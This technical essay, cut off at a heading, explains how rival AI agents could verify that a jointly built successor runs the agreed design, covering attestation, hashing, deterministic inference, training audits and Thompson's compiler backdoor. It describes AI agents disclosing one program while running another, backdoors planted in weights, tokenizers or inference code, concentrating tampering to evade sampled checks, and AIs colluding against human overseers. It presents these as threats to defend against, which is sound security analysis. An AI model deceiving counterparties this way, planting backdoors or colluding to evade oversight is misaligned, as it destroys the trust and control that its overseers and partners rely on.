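# Binding a verified AI design to the agent that actually runs

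## What has to be shown before power is handed over

Binding a verified design to a running agent means showing that the program a machine executes is the one that several parties have checked and agreed on. The problem arises whenever someone has to rely on a computer that someone else could have altered. In a mild form, a company rents a server in a distant data centre and wants to know, without ever seeing the machine, that it runs the company's own software and not a doctored copy. Most of the tools for this come from computer security. The severe form, in which the parties are rivals and stand to lose everything, comes from work on how artificial agents might cooperate.

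Suppose two AI agents, A and B, have different goals. They have decided that they lose more than they gain by competing, and they want to hand everything they own to a successor, a new agent they have designed together. Each agent, or the people behind it, is a "party" that must be convinced before it gives up its resources. A and B have bargained over what the successor will pursue and written its complete design in files, which each has examined and is satisfied with. A machine is ready to run it. Once the successor is running, A and B will transfer their computers, money and passwords to it.

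Suppose B has arranged for the machine to start a slightly different program that serves B alone. A would then hand everything to an enemy and have nothing left to resist with. B runs the same risk from A. Neither can take the transfer back, so each wants evidence beforehand that a clever, well-equipped and highly motivated opponent could not fake. Even if the design is good, they still need to establish that the machine is actually running it.

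### Building the successor together

The idea of such a merger goes back to *trade or merge?*, a message the cryptographer Wei Dai posted to the futurist mailing list SL4 (Dai, 2008). Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, but they then bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends. Two AIs face the same choice, but they can merge without recurring agency costs. They can create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical scores of how much each values an outcome) and give it all their information and physical assets. Because the new AI is built to want what they agreed on, it has no competing goals to pursue. The original AIs need to check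 only once, while constructing it, that it really will optimise what they agreed on.

Dai added in a parenthesis that this seems "much easier" than establishing what code an existing AI is running. Two days earlier, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he had opened a thread on the harder task, titled "prove your source code". He gave no argument for the comparison in the parenthesis, but one is easy to supply. Both parties can be present while a new machine is built, from the first component onwards. An existing AI has a past that its rival did not witness, and it runs on hardware controlled by an owner who has a motive to display a decoy.

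In a comment on *Freaky Fairness*, a post on the forum LessWrong about programs that read one another's code and divide their winnings, Dai later tentatively named the technology that enables this procedure "secure joint construction", shortened here to "joint construction". One AI proposes a joint decision algorithm, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then build a new AI together, each monitoring the work to make sure that the new AI implements the agreed algorithm. Finally, they transfer their resources to it and shut down.

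In the same exchange, Dai went further than he had in his 2008 mailing-list message, which treated proving an existing AI's code as hard and checking a new AI's code as easy. He now wrote that an AI that wants to prove its code to a stranger would have to rebuild itself from scratch while the stranger watches. The hard task is then possible only through the easy one, and the proof depends on how well the stranger can observe the rebuilding.

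Dai's correspondent wanted something more rigorous, ideally two small programs that could be written in Python that day. Dai replied by positing a service that takes a string of text from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string, with that string as the machine's program. Each player then chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine built from its string. In equilibrium, all the players submit the same string and transfer their resources. This is a reasonable model of the incentives, but it assumes the engineering problem is solved, since the service always builds exactly what the string specifies. Rival agents have no such service, and perhaps no third party they would both trust to run one.

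That stipulation is fairly important. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later LessWrong post, predicts that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by merging their utility functions, and concludes that they would have no use for laws to keep the peace among themselves. If neither side can tell what the merged agent runs, coordination is no longer so easy and contracts look attractive again.

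### Program equilibrium, and which program plays

Game theory has a more exact treatment of agents that act on each other's code, and it is worth working through, because the assumption that matters is easy to miss. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private resource, such as disk space, to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does. Each does best by keeping its own closed while the other opens up, and worst in the opposite case. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any payoffs in that order will serve, for instance these, with A's payoff first:

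| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one more by defecting, and the same goes for B. Two players who choose once, without any way to bind themselves, therefore end up with 1 each.

Tennenholtz let the players submit programs instead of actions, and let each program read the other's text. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching to a different program, which is the definition of a program equilibrium. Cooperation is now stable in a single round, which rational players could not achieve by choosing actions directly.

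A single stray space in the text breaks the identity test. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a more tolerant program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some fixed length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after finding a proof, and a sound proof system does not prove falsehoods. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate when the permitted length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, instead achieved cooperation with programs that simulate their opponents.

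All these results require the source code that a program reads to be the code that its opponent runs. In Tennenholtz's set-up, a single shared computer guarantees this because it receives, compares and executes both files. Critch and colleagues guarantee it by definition. Every agent in their formalism has a field that holds a valid copy of its own source code, so no agent has to prove that the copy matches what it runs.

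The equilibrium no longer holds without the shared computer. If A and B use their own machines and send each other their programs, B can send the cooperative program but run one that always defects. A's comparison succeeds, so A cooperates and gets 0 while B gets 3. Since A can foresee this, A should ignore what B sends, and both get 1 again.

The notation of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, makes the gap visible. Write run(p‖q) for the action that program p takes after reading program q. The outcome of the game between p₁ and p₂ is then

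(run(p₁‖p₂), run(p₂‖p₁)).

Each program appears twice, once as the thing that runs and once as the thing that the opponent reads. Give the two roles separate letters, r for the program that runs and d for the one that its owner discloses, and the outcome becomes

(run(r₁‖d₂), run(r₂‖d₁)).

The theorems cover the case where r₁ = d₁ and r₂ = d₂. Outside the model, somebody has to establish those two equations.

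Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and relax it. In their extended model, a program receives only a belief about its opponent, which may leave several candidates open but still depends on the program the opponent really submitted. They note that if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are in effect back in the ordinary game, where both defect. An unsupported disclosure has the same effect, since B can display the same text whatever it runs. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a simulated population. They worry about this because they are concerned with AIs that collude against human overseers. These results concern small formal games, not real machines, but they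 fit the simple argument that evidence about what runs makes cooperation possible.

Joint construction also closes another gap in the classical set-up. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select, and he assumes, as is usual in game theory, that those actions will be taken. A jointly built successor that holds the resources itself doesn't depend on its makers to carry out its decisions.

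### Proofs about the wrong program

Nisan Stiennon stated the difficulty most sharply, in comments printed within *Proof of Collusion*, a LessWrong post that its author describes as a smattering of ideas. The post describes hypothetical AIs that prove to one another that they will keep an agreement. Each AI analyses its own neural network and produces a formal, presumably enormous, proof about its behaviour. It then converts the proof into a form that others can check by reading a few random bits, and uses cryptography to keep them from learning anything else about the network.

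Stiennon replied that this machinery lets an agent A1 prove that it possesses an agent A2 with certain properties, but that cooperation also requires a proof that A1 and A2 are the same. Otherwise A1 can write a legible, cooperative A2, prove whatever the other side asks about it, and then ignore A2 and do as it likes. If he were an AI, he said, he could write DUPOC, show it to you and claim that it was his source code, and you would cooperate while he defected.

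Even a flawless proof is not enough here, because it is about a text, and the other party needs to know about a physical machine. One answer to *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a question on the same forum, says that what code a piece of hardware executes is an empirical fact, learned by observation. One might attach instruments to the processor, extract the contents of its memory and reconstruct the program from them. The answer concedes that this is hard and unsolved.

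Stiennon thought that a combination of measures could prove A1 and A2 to be the same. He named four:

- secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated regions of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's own operating system (the general term is trusted execution environment, or TEE);
- secure boot, in which a machine refuses to start software that lacks an approved signature;
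- audits of the factories that make the chips;
- probabilistically checkable proofs for the chip designs, that is, proofs in the spot-checkable form described above.

The list is one sentence that opens with "I think" and ends in "etc.", so it is a set of directions rather than a protocol. The directions are sensible, though. An enclave is only as trustworthy as the processor around it, so the list covers the factory and the circuit diagram as well as the software.

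For an agent that already exists, even the full list is incomplete. Another answer in the source-code thread proposes that each party keep detailed logs that the other may audit at any time, but notes that the logs could show only that certain code is running, not that no other code is running alongside it. To rule that out, A would have to know how much computing power B has. If B's total capacity is X and the agreed program needs Y, A could demand that B use the remaining X − Y on puzzles that are laborious to solve and easy to check, leaving none for secret work. A commenter replied that B might slow its hardware down to hide capacity, or might know a faster algorithm than A expects. Both objections seem right, and B has every reason to understate its spare capacity.

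With joint construction, A needs to know only what runs on the one machine that will receive the resources. B's private code stops mattering to the extent that B has really handed its resources over. A participant in the thread, who credits the idea to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that two parties who watch a construction on neutral ground have equally little control over the surroundings, whereas a rival inspected on its own premises has more opportunity to deceive. A sceptic replied that trusting the new agent poses the original problem again, and that the parties had only made it "a bit harder" to deceive each other.

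The sceptic is partly right. Neutral ground removes B's control over the building and the machine's past, and that control is a large part of why an existing agent is so hard to verify. But A cannot tell which program a chip is executing by standing next to it, and both parties rely on chips, startup software and compilers made by others. They therefore have to measure what the machine is running as well as watch it, and explaining how requires some terms from computer security.

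### Hashes, signatures and what lies beneath them

A **cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. A and B can therefore check that they have the same terabytes of code and neural-network weights by comparing one short line of text. This works because it is infeasible to find a different file with the same fingerprint. Since A and B are rivals, it must also be infeasible to prepare two files in advance that share a fingerprint. Otherwise B could offer the harmless one for inspection and install the other. That attack is much easier than matching a file someone else has chosen, and the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are both vulnerable to it. Against SHA-256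 it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

A hash identifies a file, but identifying who sent a message about it requires a **digital signature**, which uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and the check fails if the message has changed since it was signed. Suppose a machine signs a report that it has loaded the file with a particular hash. If the signature is valid, A knows that the report came from a holder of the private key and that nobody altered it on the way. The report could still be false, and A can't tell where the key is, because a thief with a copy could produce equally valid signatures.

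The machine that makes the report also has to be checked, and this happens in stages as it starts up. The chip's built-in software computes the hash of a small loader, the loader computes the hash of the operating system, and the operating system computes the hash of the successor's program before starting it. The chain begins with a component that nothing else checked, called the **root of trust**. The parties have to assume that it reports correctly, because nothing beneath it could reveal a false report. They need other evidence, such as an inspection of the chip or its maker's record, to judge whether it deserves that trust.

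The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. It includes the root of trust, the processor, the storage that guards the signing key, and any program with enough privilege to falsify the report. It also includes the computer on which A checks the signature, which A may overlook because A owns it. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small because one exploitable fault in it can invalidate the claim. When A and B are rivals, A's trusted computing base should also contain nothing that B could have altered without A noticing, and vice versa. It is not obvious that any machine now on sale meets both conditions.

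### Five links from the design to the running agent

With these terms the task divides into five links. All of them must hold before A or B has good reason to let go.

1. **The agreed files.** Both parties must mean the same bytes, including the weights, the settings and anything else that changes how the successor behaves. They fix the hashes of these files in advance.
2. **The build tools.** A and B examined source code, which people and agents can read, but a machine runs the executable that a compiler makes from it. A dishonest compiler can add something on the way, and Ken Thompson showed that it can do so even when the compiler's own source code is clean.
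3. **What the machine loaded.** The machine takes a measurement of each component, meaning that it computes the component's hash before running it. The parties compare the result with a reference value, the measurement that the agreed design should produce. When the machine sends signed measurements to a verifier elsewhere, the procedure is called remote attestation.
4. **Which machine, and when.** A truthful report from an honest machine is worthless if the resources go to a different machine, or if somebody replaced the program after the report.
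5. **The hardware.** The other links take for granted that the chips do what their published designs specify. A hidden change in the design or the manufacture would undo them all.

Requiring a mathematical proof that each result came from the agreed program would also reduce reliance on the machine itself, and so on the links that concern loading and hardware. Producing these proofs would take extra computation.

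All five links must hold, so an attacker needs to break only one. If each held with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others, all five would hold about 95 per cent of the time, leaving each party with roughly a one in twenty chance of losing everything. The assumption of independence is also generous, because a rival will look for the weakest link and put its whole effort there.

A perfect chain would still give no evidence that the design was wise. If A and B agreed on a foolish goal, the chain would deliver an agent that pursues it. Nor would the chain reveal hidden flaws. *Proof of Collusion* raises the possibility that an AI could plant backdoors in code that act only under particular conditions and that no inspector could find, even with great computing power. If B put such a backdoor into the design and A's examination missed it, the backdoor would be part of the agreed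 files. The hashes would cover it, honest tools would compile it, and the machine's measurements would match their reference values exactly.

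## Fixing exactly what the agreed design is

A and B have each audited the design. Before they can check a running machine against it, they must turn it into reference hashes to compare with the machine's measurements. Computing the hashes is easy, but leaving something out is dangerous, because B can change anything the hashes don't cover and still pass every check.

### What the hashes have to cover

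When the successor is a language model, its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on the files and settings around them. Hashing only the weights would cover nearly all the bytes in a large model, but it would not fix those files and settings.

| Component | What B could do if the hashes left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Install a differently trained model, or edit some of the numbers to plant a backdoor |
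| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered pieces) | Swap the numbers for two words, so that the model reads "refuse" where the text has "approve" |
| Inference code (the program that runs the weights) | Watch for a secret phrase and overwrite the model's answer when it appears |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Try seeds in private until one makes the successor's early decisions suit B |
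| Numerical precision | Round the weights more coarsely than the version A tested, having prepared weights that misbehave only after rounding |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Add a line telling the successor to favour B in doubtful cases |
| Tools (programs and services the successor can call) | Replace the tool that looks up account balances with one that returns false figures |
| Memory (stored notes and records) | Plant a record of a promise that A never made |
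| Rules for later updates | Install anything at all the day after the handover |

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a situation close to A and B's, in which parties who distrust one another share a single model inside a TEE. In one application, a system prompt specifies what the model computes from everyone's private data. Ordinary remote attestation, as they define it, signs a hash of the code. If that hash left out the prompt, whoever ran the machine could change what the model computes while keeping the same code and weights.

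Tools are the hardest item to specify exactly. If a tool runs on the successor's own machine, A and B can hash it like any other program. If it runs elsewhere, they can hash only its name and request format, and its owner can change what it does at any time. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, compares this to dynamic linking, where a program loads a library only as it runs, so the combined program never exists as one file. A and B would do better to assume, when they audit the successor, that a remote tool may return anything.

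Memory is simpler to specify if the successor starts with none. If it has to inherit knowledge from A and B, they should agree on the file containing that knowledge and hash it too.

### One value for the whole design

The parties could exchange a list of hashes, one for each file. It is tidier to hash the hashes, which gives a single value for everything. A **Merkle root** does this in layers: hash each file, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains. For four files with hashes h₁ to h₄, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end,

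root = H( H(h₁‖h₂) ‖ H(h₃‖h₄) ).

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit numbers instead. We combine two of them by adding 7 times the left number to 3 times the right number and keeping the last three digits. Anyone could forge hashes made with this rule, so in practice SHA-256 takes its place. Suppose B alters one weight in the second of two weight files.

| | Agreed design | One weight altered |
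|---|---|---|
| Weights, first file | 412 | 412 |
| Weights, second file | 805 | 264 |
| Tokenizer | 130 | 130 |
| System prompt | 667 | 667 |
| Pair: both weight files | 299 | 676 |
| Pair: tokenizer and prompt | 911 | 911 |
| **Root** | **826** | **465** |

The altered weight changes the hash of its file, then the hash of its pair, then the root. With SHA-256, the root could stay the same only if B had found two different inputs with the same hash.

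The layers also let A check one part of the design without loading the rest, including terabytes of weights. To confirm that a prompt belongs to the design, A recomputes the root from the prompt, the tokenizer's hash and the hash of the weights pair. In a tree with a million pieces, such a check takes about 20 extra hashes. A file's position in the tree should also fix its role, because the agreed files may include hostile prompts for testing, and B shouldn't be able to load one as the system prompt.

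Each party has to compute the root from the copy it audited, since a root supplied by B shows only that B hashed something. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, similarly says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a hash of cloud software means something only once it is tied to, for example, an audit.

### The same files can give different answers

If the roots match, the files are identical, but the successor may still give different answers from those A saw in testing.

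Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) gives 0, because −999.6 rounds to −1000. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every word, and their order on a graphics processor (GPU) depends partly on how much work the GPU has at the time.

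*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A GPU has to add a, b, c and d for one request. If the request arrives alone, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it handles four requests in a batch, each unit takes whole requests and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The results can differ in the last digits. This usually has no effect, but when two candidate words are almost tied, it can make the model choose a different word and continue from there.

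Changing the hardware adds discrepancies, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on chips from different makers. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can also differ on a single machine if it schedules the work differently.

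A successor that chooses a different synonym under heavy load has not broken the agreement, but this variation makes tampering harder for A to detect. If outputs were exactly repeatable, A could rerun any recorded answer on its own copy and treat a single differing bit as a sign of tampering. Otherwise, A has to allow a margin of error, as statistical checks of inference do, and B can try to hide changes within it.

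In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation between repeated runs to batch size. To fix this, it wrote GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order. Hatta reports that these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

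How much determinism slows a server depends heavily on the set-up. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Making that answer repeatable cut the throughput of the entire batch by 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent and found a faster method. Most of the fast routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch with dummy entries up to one fixed size. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds without determinism, 88.4 with fixed-order routines and 32.6 with CoRun.

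A server's "deterministic mode" may also not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) use a strict standard under which, with the weights, hardware and software fixed, the same prompt and random state must give the same bits at every position, however the server schedules its work. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, in two configurations each. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test.

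Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching cannot change its results if the compiler and the GPU behave as they assume. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The engine generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but was slower than SGLang's.

These guarantees hold only within one type of chip. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, number format or software version, as do Qin and colleagues. A and B should therefore include the chip model, the compiler version and the choice of GPU routines in the design, and hash them with the rest. Determinism also doesn't make the engine correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always answers with zeros would pass. Still, the slowdown seems acceptable, because it matters much less to two agents about to stake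 everything they own than to a company selling answers by the million.

### When the parties audited a recipe

So far A and B have had finished weights to examine. But nobody can tell what a trillion numbers will do by reading them, and a party that supplies weights may have hidden something in them. A and B might prefer to agree on a recipe (the training data, the training program and its settings) and then train the successor together, which suits joint construction well. They can hash the recipe in advance, but they can't know the hash of the weights until they have trained them.

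With ordinary software, a reproducible build would settle the matter, but training is not reproducible by default. Rounding differences enter at every step and carry into the next, so two honest runs of the same recipe end in different weights. If B's run ends in a different file from A's, A can't tell whether rounding or sabotage caused the difference. A also can't dismiss small differences as harmless because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor.

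Donaghy and colleagues removed the differences by fixing the order of additions within and between chips and making all hardware round the same way. They also made the order of the training data independent of how many machines took part. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, this way on 400 billion tokens (fragments of words). Any step of the run gives the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a full copy of the model every 100 steps, so an auditor can replay one step on a single machine and compare hashes.

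The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, at between a fifth and a seventh of the speed of a standard implementation. Rivals would best use the method by each running the whole recipe on their own hardware and comparing the final hashes. If the hashes match, neither party has to trust the other's computers. Both would still depend on the same library of arithmetic routines, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary, so they would have to inspect it.

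Donaghy and colleagues envisioned a more modest arrangement, in which many auditors each replay a few steps and together cover the run. A party that trusts none of those auditors has to replay all 80,957 steps itself, which is about as much work as training the model again. The method is also unproven on the largest models. Hatta thinks that, at 2026 prices, full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model is not a meaningful demand on most developers.

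Recording the training as it happens and checking samples of the record takes less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer's machine writes an entry for each step, with compact fingerprints of the weights before the step, the data, and the weights after it. Each entry is signed and depends on the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected. The system replays about 1 per cent of the steps to check that training on the recorded data turns the old weights into the new ones. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as without the system.

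Liu and Sharma report that data tampering on the scale a backdoor requires is almost certain to be detected. They spread the tampering evenly over the run, however, whereas B would concentrate it in as few steps as possible. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, the probability that B escapes detection after k false steps is 0.99ᵏ, which is 8 per cent for 250 steps and 90 per cent for ten.

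The program that signs the record is a bigger worry. In the fast version, it runs on the trainer's own machine, protected only by obfuscation, meaning Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to stop the trainer from copying or altering it. They acknowledge that they assume this works. The assumption is reasonable when the trainer is a research group submitting a model to a leaderboard, but not when the trainer is an opponent who may be cleverer than whoever wrote the obfuscation.

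*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the checking inside a TEE instead. Its system, AFTune, covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by a cloud company whose client never sees the weights. Both sides start from a base model with a known hash. AFTune divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company stores only the values at the edges of each block and sends the client hashes of those values.

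After training, the client picks blocks at random, and a TEE on the company's premises recomputes them. The stored values must match their hashes, and the recomputed results must match the stored ones to within rounding error. The client chooses only after the company has sent all its hashes, so the company can't confine its cheating to blocks it knows won't be checked.

Recording added 11 to 28 per cent to the training time of Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36 per cent to that of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. It also took between 131 and 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating touches. If it touches k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance is roughly

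1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

If a company skips half the training steps, it falsifies half the blocks, and checking 5 per cent of all blocks will expose this 99.3 per cent of the time. But altering a tenth of the weights at one step may affect only one block, in which case the client has to check half of all blocks for an even chance of detecting the change.

Jin and colleagues add that the risk of exposure deters cheating, since a single detection destroys trust for good. This deterrent helps a client who will deal with the same company again. But A has only one deal to make and can't recover from losing it, so A should check every block, as Jin and colleagues allow an extremely cautious client to do. Their detection rates imply that the Llama run has about 136 medium-sized blocks, each of which takes about 48 seconds to check. One TEE would need about an hour and fifty minutes to check 76 seconds of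 training. Many TEEs can share the work, so the main obstacle is cost.

The allowance for rounding error also needs care. When Jin and colleagues checked the outputs of finished models, they found that deliberate manipulation could hide within rounding error in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but not with 32-bit numbers. In training, the attacks they tried needed changes far larger than the rounding error, even in bfloat16. B might still find a subtler attack. Exact replay would leave no allowance to exploit, so the parties have good reason to use the slower method of Donaghy and colleagues if they can tolerate the slowdown.

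Whichever method they use, training produces a file. Once A and B are satisfied that the file came from the recipe, they add its hash to the tree.

### A successor that changes after approval

A hash describes the successor at the moment it starts. If the successor learns, its weights will change and their hash will no longer match the reference values. A and B may want the successor to last for a very long time, so they have to decide beforehand which changes to allow.

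They could **freeze the design**, so that the weights, code and prompt never change and anyone could compare them with the original root at any time. But a frozen agent can't repair its own faults, and it may fall behind competitors outside the merger. Even with fixed weights, an agent with a growing memory still changes, because what it remembers affects what it does, so strict freezing would mean wiping the memory too.

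A and B could **re-approve each update**, creating a new root each time and using a machine that runs only versions both have signed. This gives the tightest control over change, but Dai's merger procedure ends with A and B shutting down, so each would have to leave behind a remnant that could examine and sign new versions. Either remnant could then block an urgent repair until it won a concession, which would bring back the bargaining that A and B merged to avoid. If the successor became much more capable than the remnants, they would also be signing updates they couldn't understand. A public log of versions would at least prevent secret replacements, although the Trusted Computing Group notes that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software.

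Or they could **attest the update rule**, approving a procedure for change and then checking that every change followed it. Let sₜ be the successor's complete state after t updates, xₜ the data it learns from next, and U the agreed rule, so that

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ).

The machine keeps a log in which each entry depends on the last:

Lₜ₊₁ = H( Lₜ ‖ H(xₜ) ‖ H(sₜ₊₁) ),

where L₀ is the agreed root. Anyone with the log, the data and the starting state can replay the updates and confirm that the present state descends from the approved one by the approved rule. Liu and Sharma say that their method works for any self-contained rule for updating weights, so it could reduce the cost of checking. Hatta asks for a similar log from self-improving systems, covering every saved version, every change a system makes to its own training code and every dataset it creates for itself.

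A complete log would not show that the successor had changed for the better. The rule U fixes how the successor learns, but someone who can choose what it learns from can steer it without breaking the rule. The problem is harder if the successor may rewrite U itself. Hatta would require each rewritten rule to stay reproducible and auditable through every later rewrite, but calls this an open research problem and says no existing architecture demonstrably meets the requirement. Even a solution would preserve only the ability to check the successor, and its goals could still drift.

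It is also unclear who would act on such a log. The Trusted Computing Group stresses that a verifier needs something to grant or withhold, because an attestation that nobody enforces has no effect on security. A can withhold everything it owns until the handover, but nothing afterwards unless the parties kept remnants with a veto, so it has to make sure during the audit that the update rule is acceptable. A and B should probably freeze the successor until the handover is complete, so that the evidence stays true for as long as they can still act on it. The successor can then start learning under a rule already in the agreed files.

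## Checking the tools that turn the design into a program

Some of the files that A and B have hashed are source code, which a **compiler** has to translate into an **executable**, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. Reading the compiler's source code isn't enough for A to make sure that the compiler adds nothing to the program. The compiler is itself an executable produced by an earlier compiler, so an attacker can hide a backdoor in it that doesn't appear in any source code.

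### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how to build the attack in three stages in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. That seems to require a text that contains itself, but a program can do it by using one piece of text twice, as in this English version:

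> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write the whole line again. Thompson noted that such a program can contain any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.

His next example was the C compiler, which is itself written in C. C programmers type codes for characters that don't print, such as \n for a new line. Suppose the compiler's programmers want to add \v, for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v and would reject source code that used it, so they first define \v as 11, the character's number, then compile and install that version. The new compiler recognises \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still contains it, because each one gets it from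 the executable that compiled it.

Thompson then built the **trusting-trust attack**. He added a rule to the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it inserted code that accepted a particular password for any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this rule, so he added a second one that inserted both rules whenever the compiler compiled its own source. The inserted code has to include a copy of itself, which is why he needed the self-reproducing program. He compiled and installed this version, then deleted both rules from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a backdoored compiler, which produced a backdoored login program.

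Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who uses untrusted tools. He used a compiler as his example, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader, or even the microcode inside a processor. He said these bugs are harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

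He also said that the idea wasn't his. He had read it in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system designed for security, and he asked his audience for the reference. It was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They had considered backdoors, or "trap doors", placed directly in executables, which a customer could remove by recompiling the system from clean source. They pointed out that a trap door in the compiler would survive recompilation.

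Recompiling was a serious plan at the time. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, which made Multics, to hand over the source code for this purpose. They had also planted a harmless trap door in the development system to see what would happen, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their earlier report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error turned up during an audit at General Motors.

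Thompson's own attack consists of only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Russ Cox got the code from Thompson and ran it on an emulator of 1970s Unix, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code only looks for a distinctive line of text in the program being compiled and adds to it, whereas Cox had expected it to analyse the program's structure. The backdoor increased the compiler's size from 10,724 bytes to 12,918.

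Accounts differ on whether anyone detected the attack. Thompson got another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler, and the security researcher David A. Wheeler wrote in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) that the attack was never detected. He added that Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a tool for reading executables, to hide the backdoor. Cox compared several accounts and concluded that the group did notice something, because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. The group eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing itself, though Thompson says they never worked out what it was. A should not count on B leaving a similar bug.

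The attack has also occurred outside the laboratory. A page at NYU describes a 2009 worm, Win32.Induc.A, that attacked the Delphi compiler to insert its own code into the applications people built.

### Why matching builds are not enough

Before A and B can compare executables, they need a **reproducible build**, in which the same source, built in a specified environment, always produces a bit-for-bit identical executable. Compilers often prevent this by writing incidental facts into their output. Cox lists the time, the current directory and the user's name among the common examples. In his experiment, two copies of the backdoored compiler differed in six bytes because one source file was named ccevil.c and the other cc.c.

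Developers remove these inputs or fix their values. A and B can then each compile the agreed source on their own machines and compare hashes. If B has tampered with its executable after compiling it, the hashes will differ.

Comparing hashes from separate builds does not detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. Suppose A and B download the same popular compiler, and it contains a backdoor that adds a few instructions whenever it compiles inference code. They compile clean source with it and get the same corrupted executable, so their hashes match. If a thousand other people repeat the build with that compiler, they will get the same hash too, which shows only that they all used the same tools.

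Rebuilding the compiler from its own source doesn't help either. When Cox used the backdoored compiler to compile the clean source, he got the backdoored compiler back. A trusting-trust attack is designed to survive recompilation, so the compromised compiler passes a test of whether it can reproduce itself.

### Diverse double-compiling

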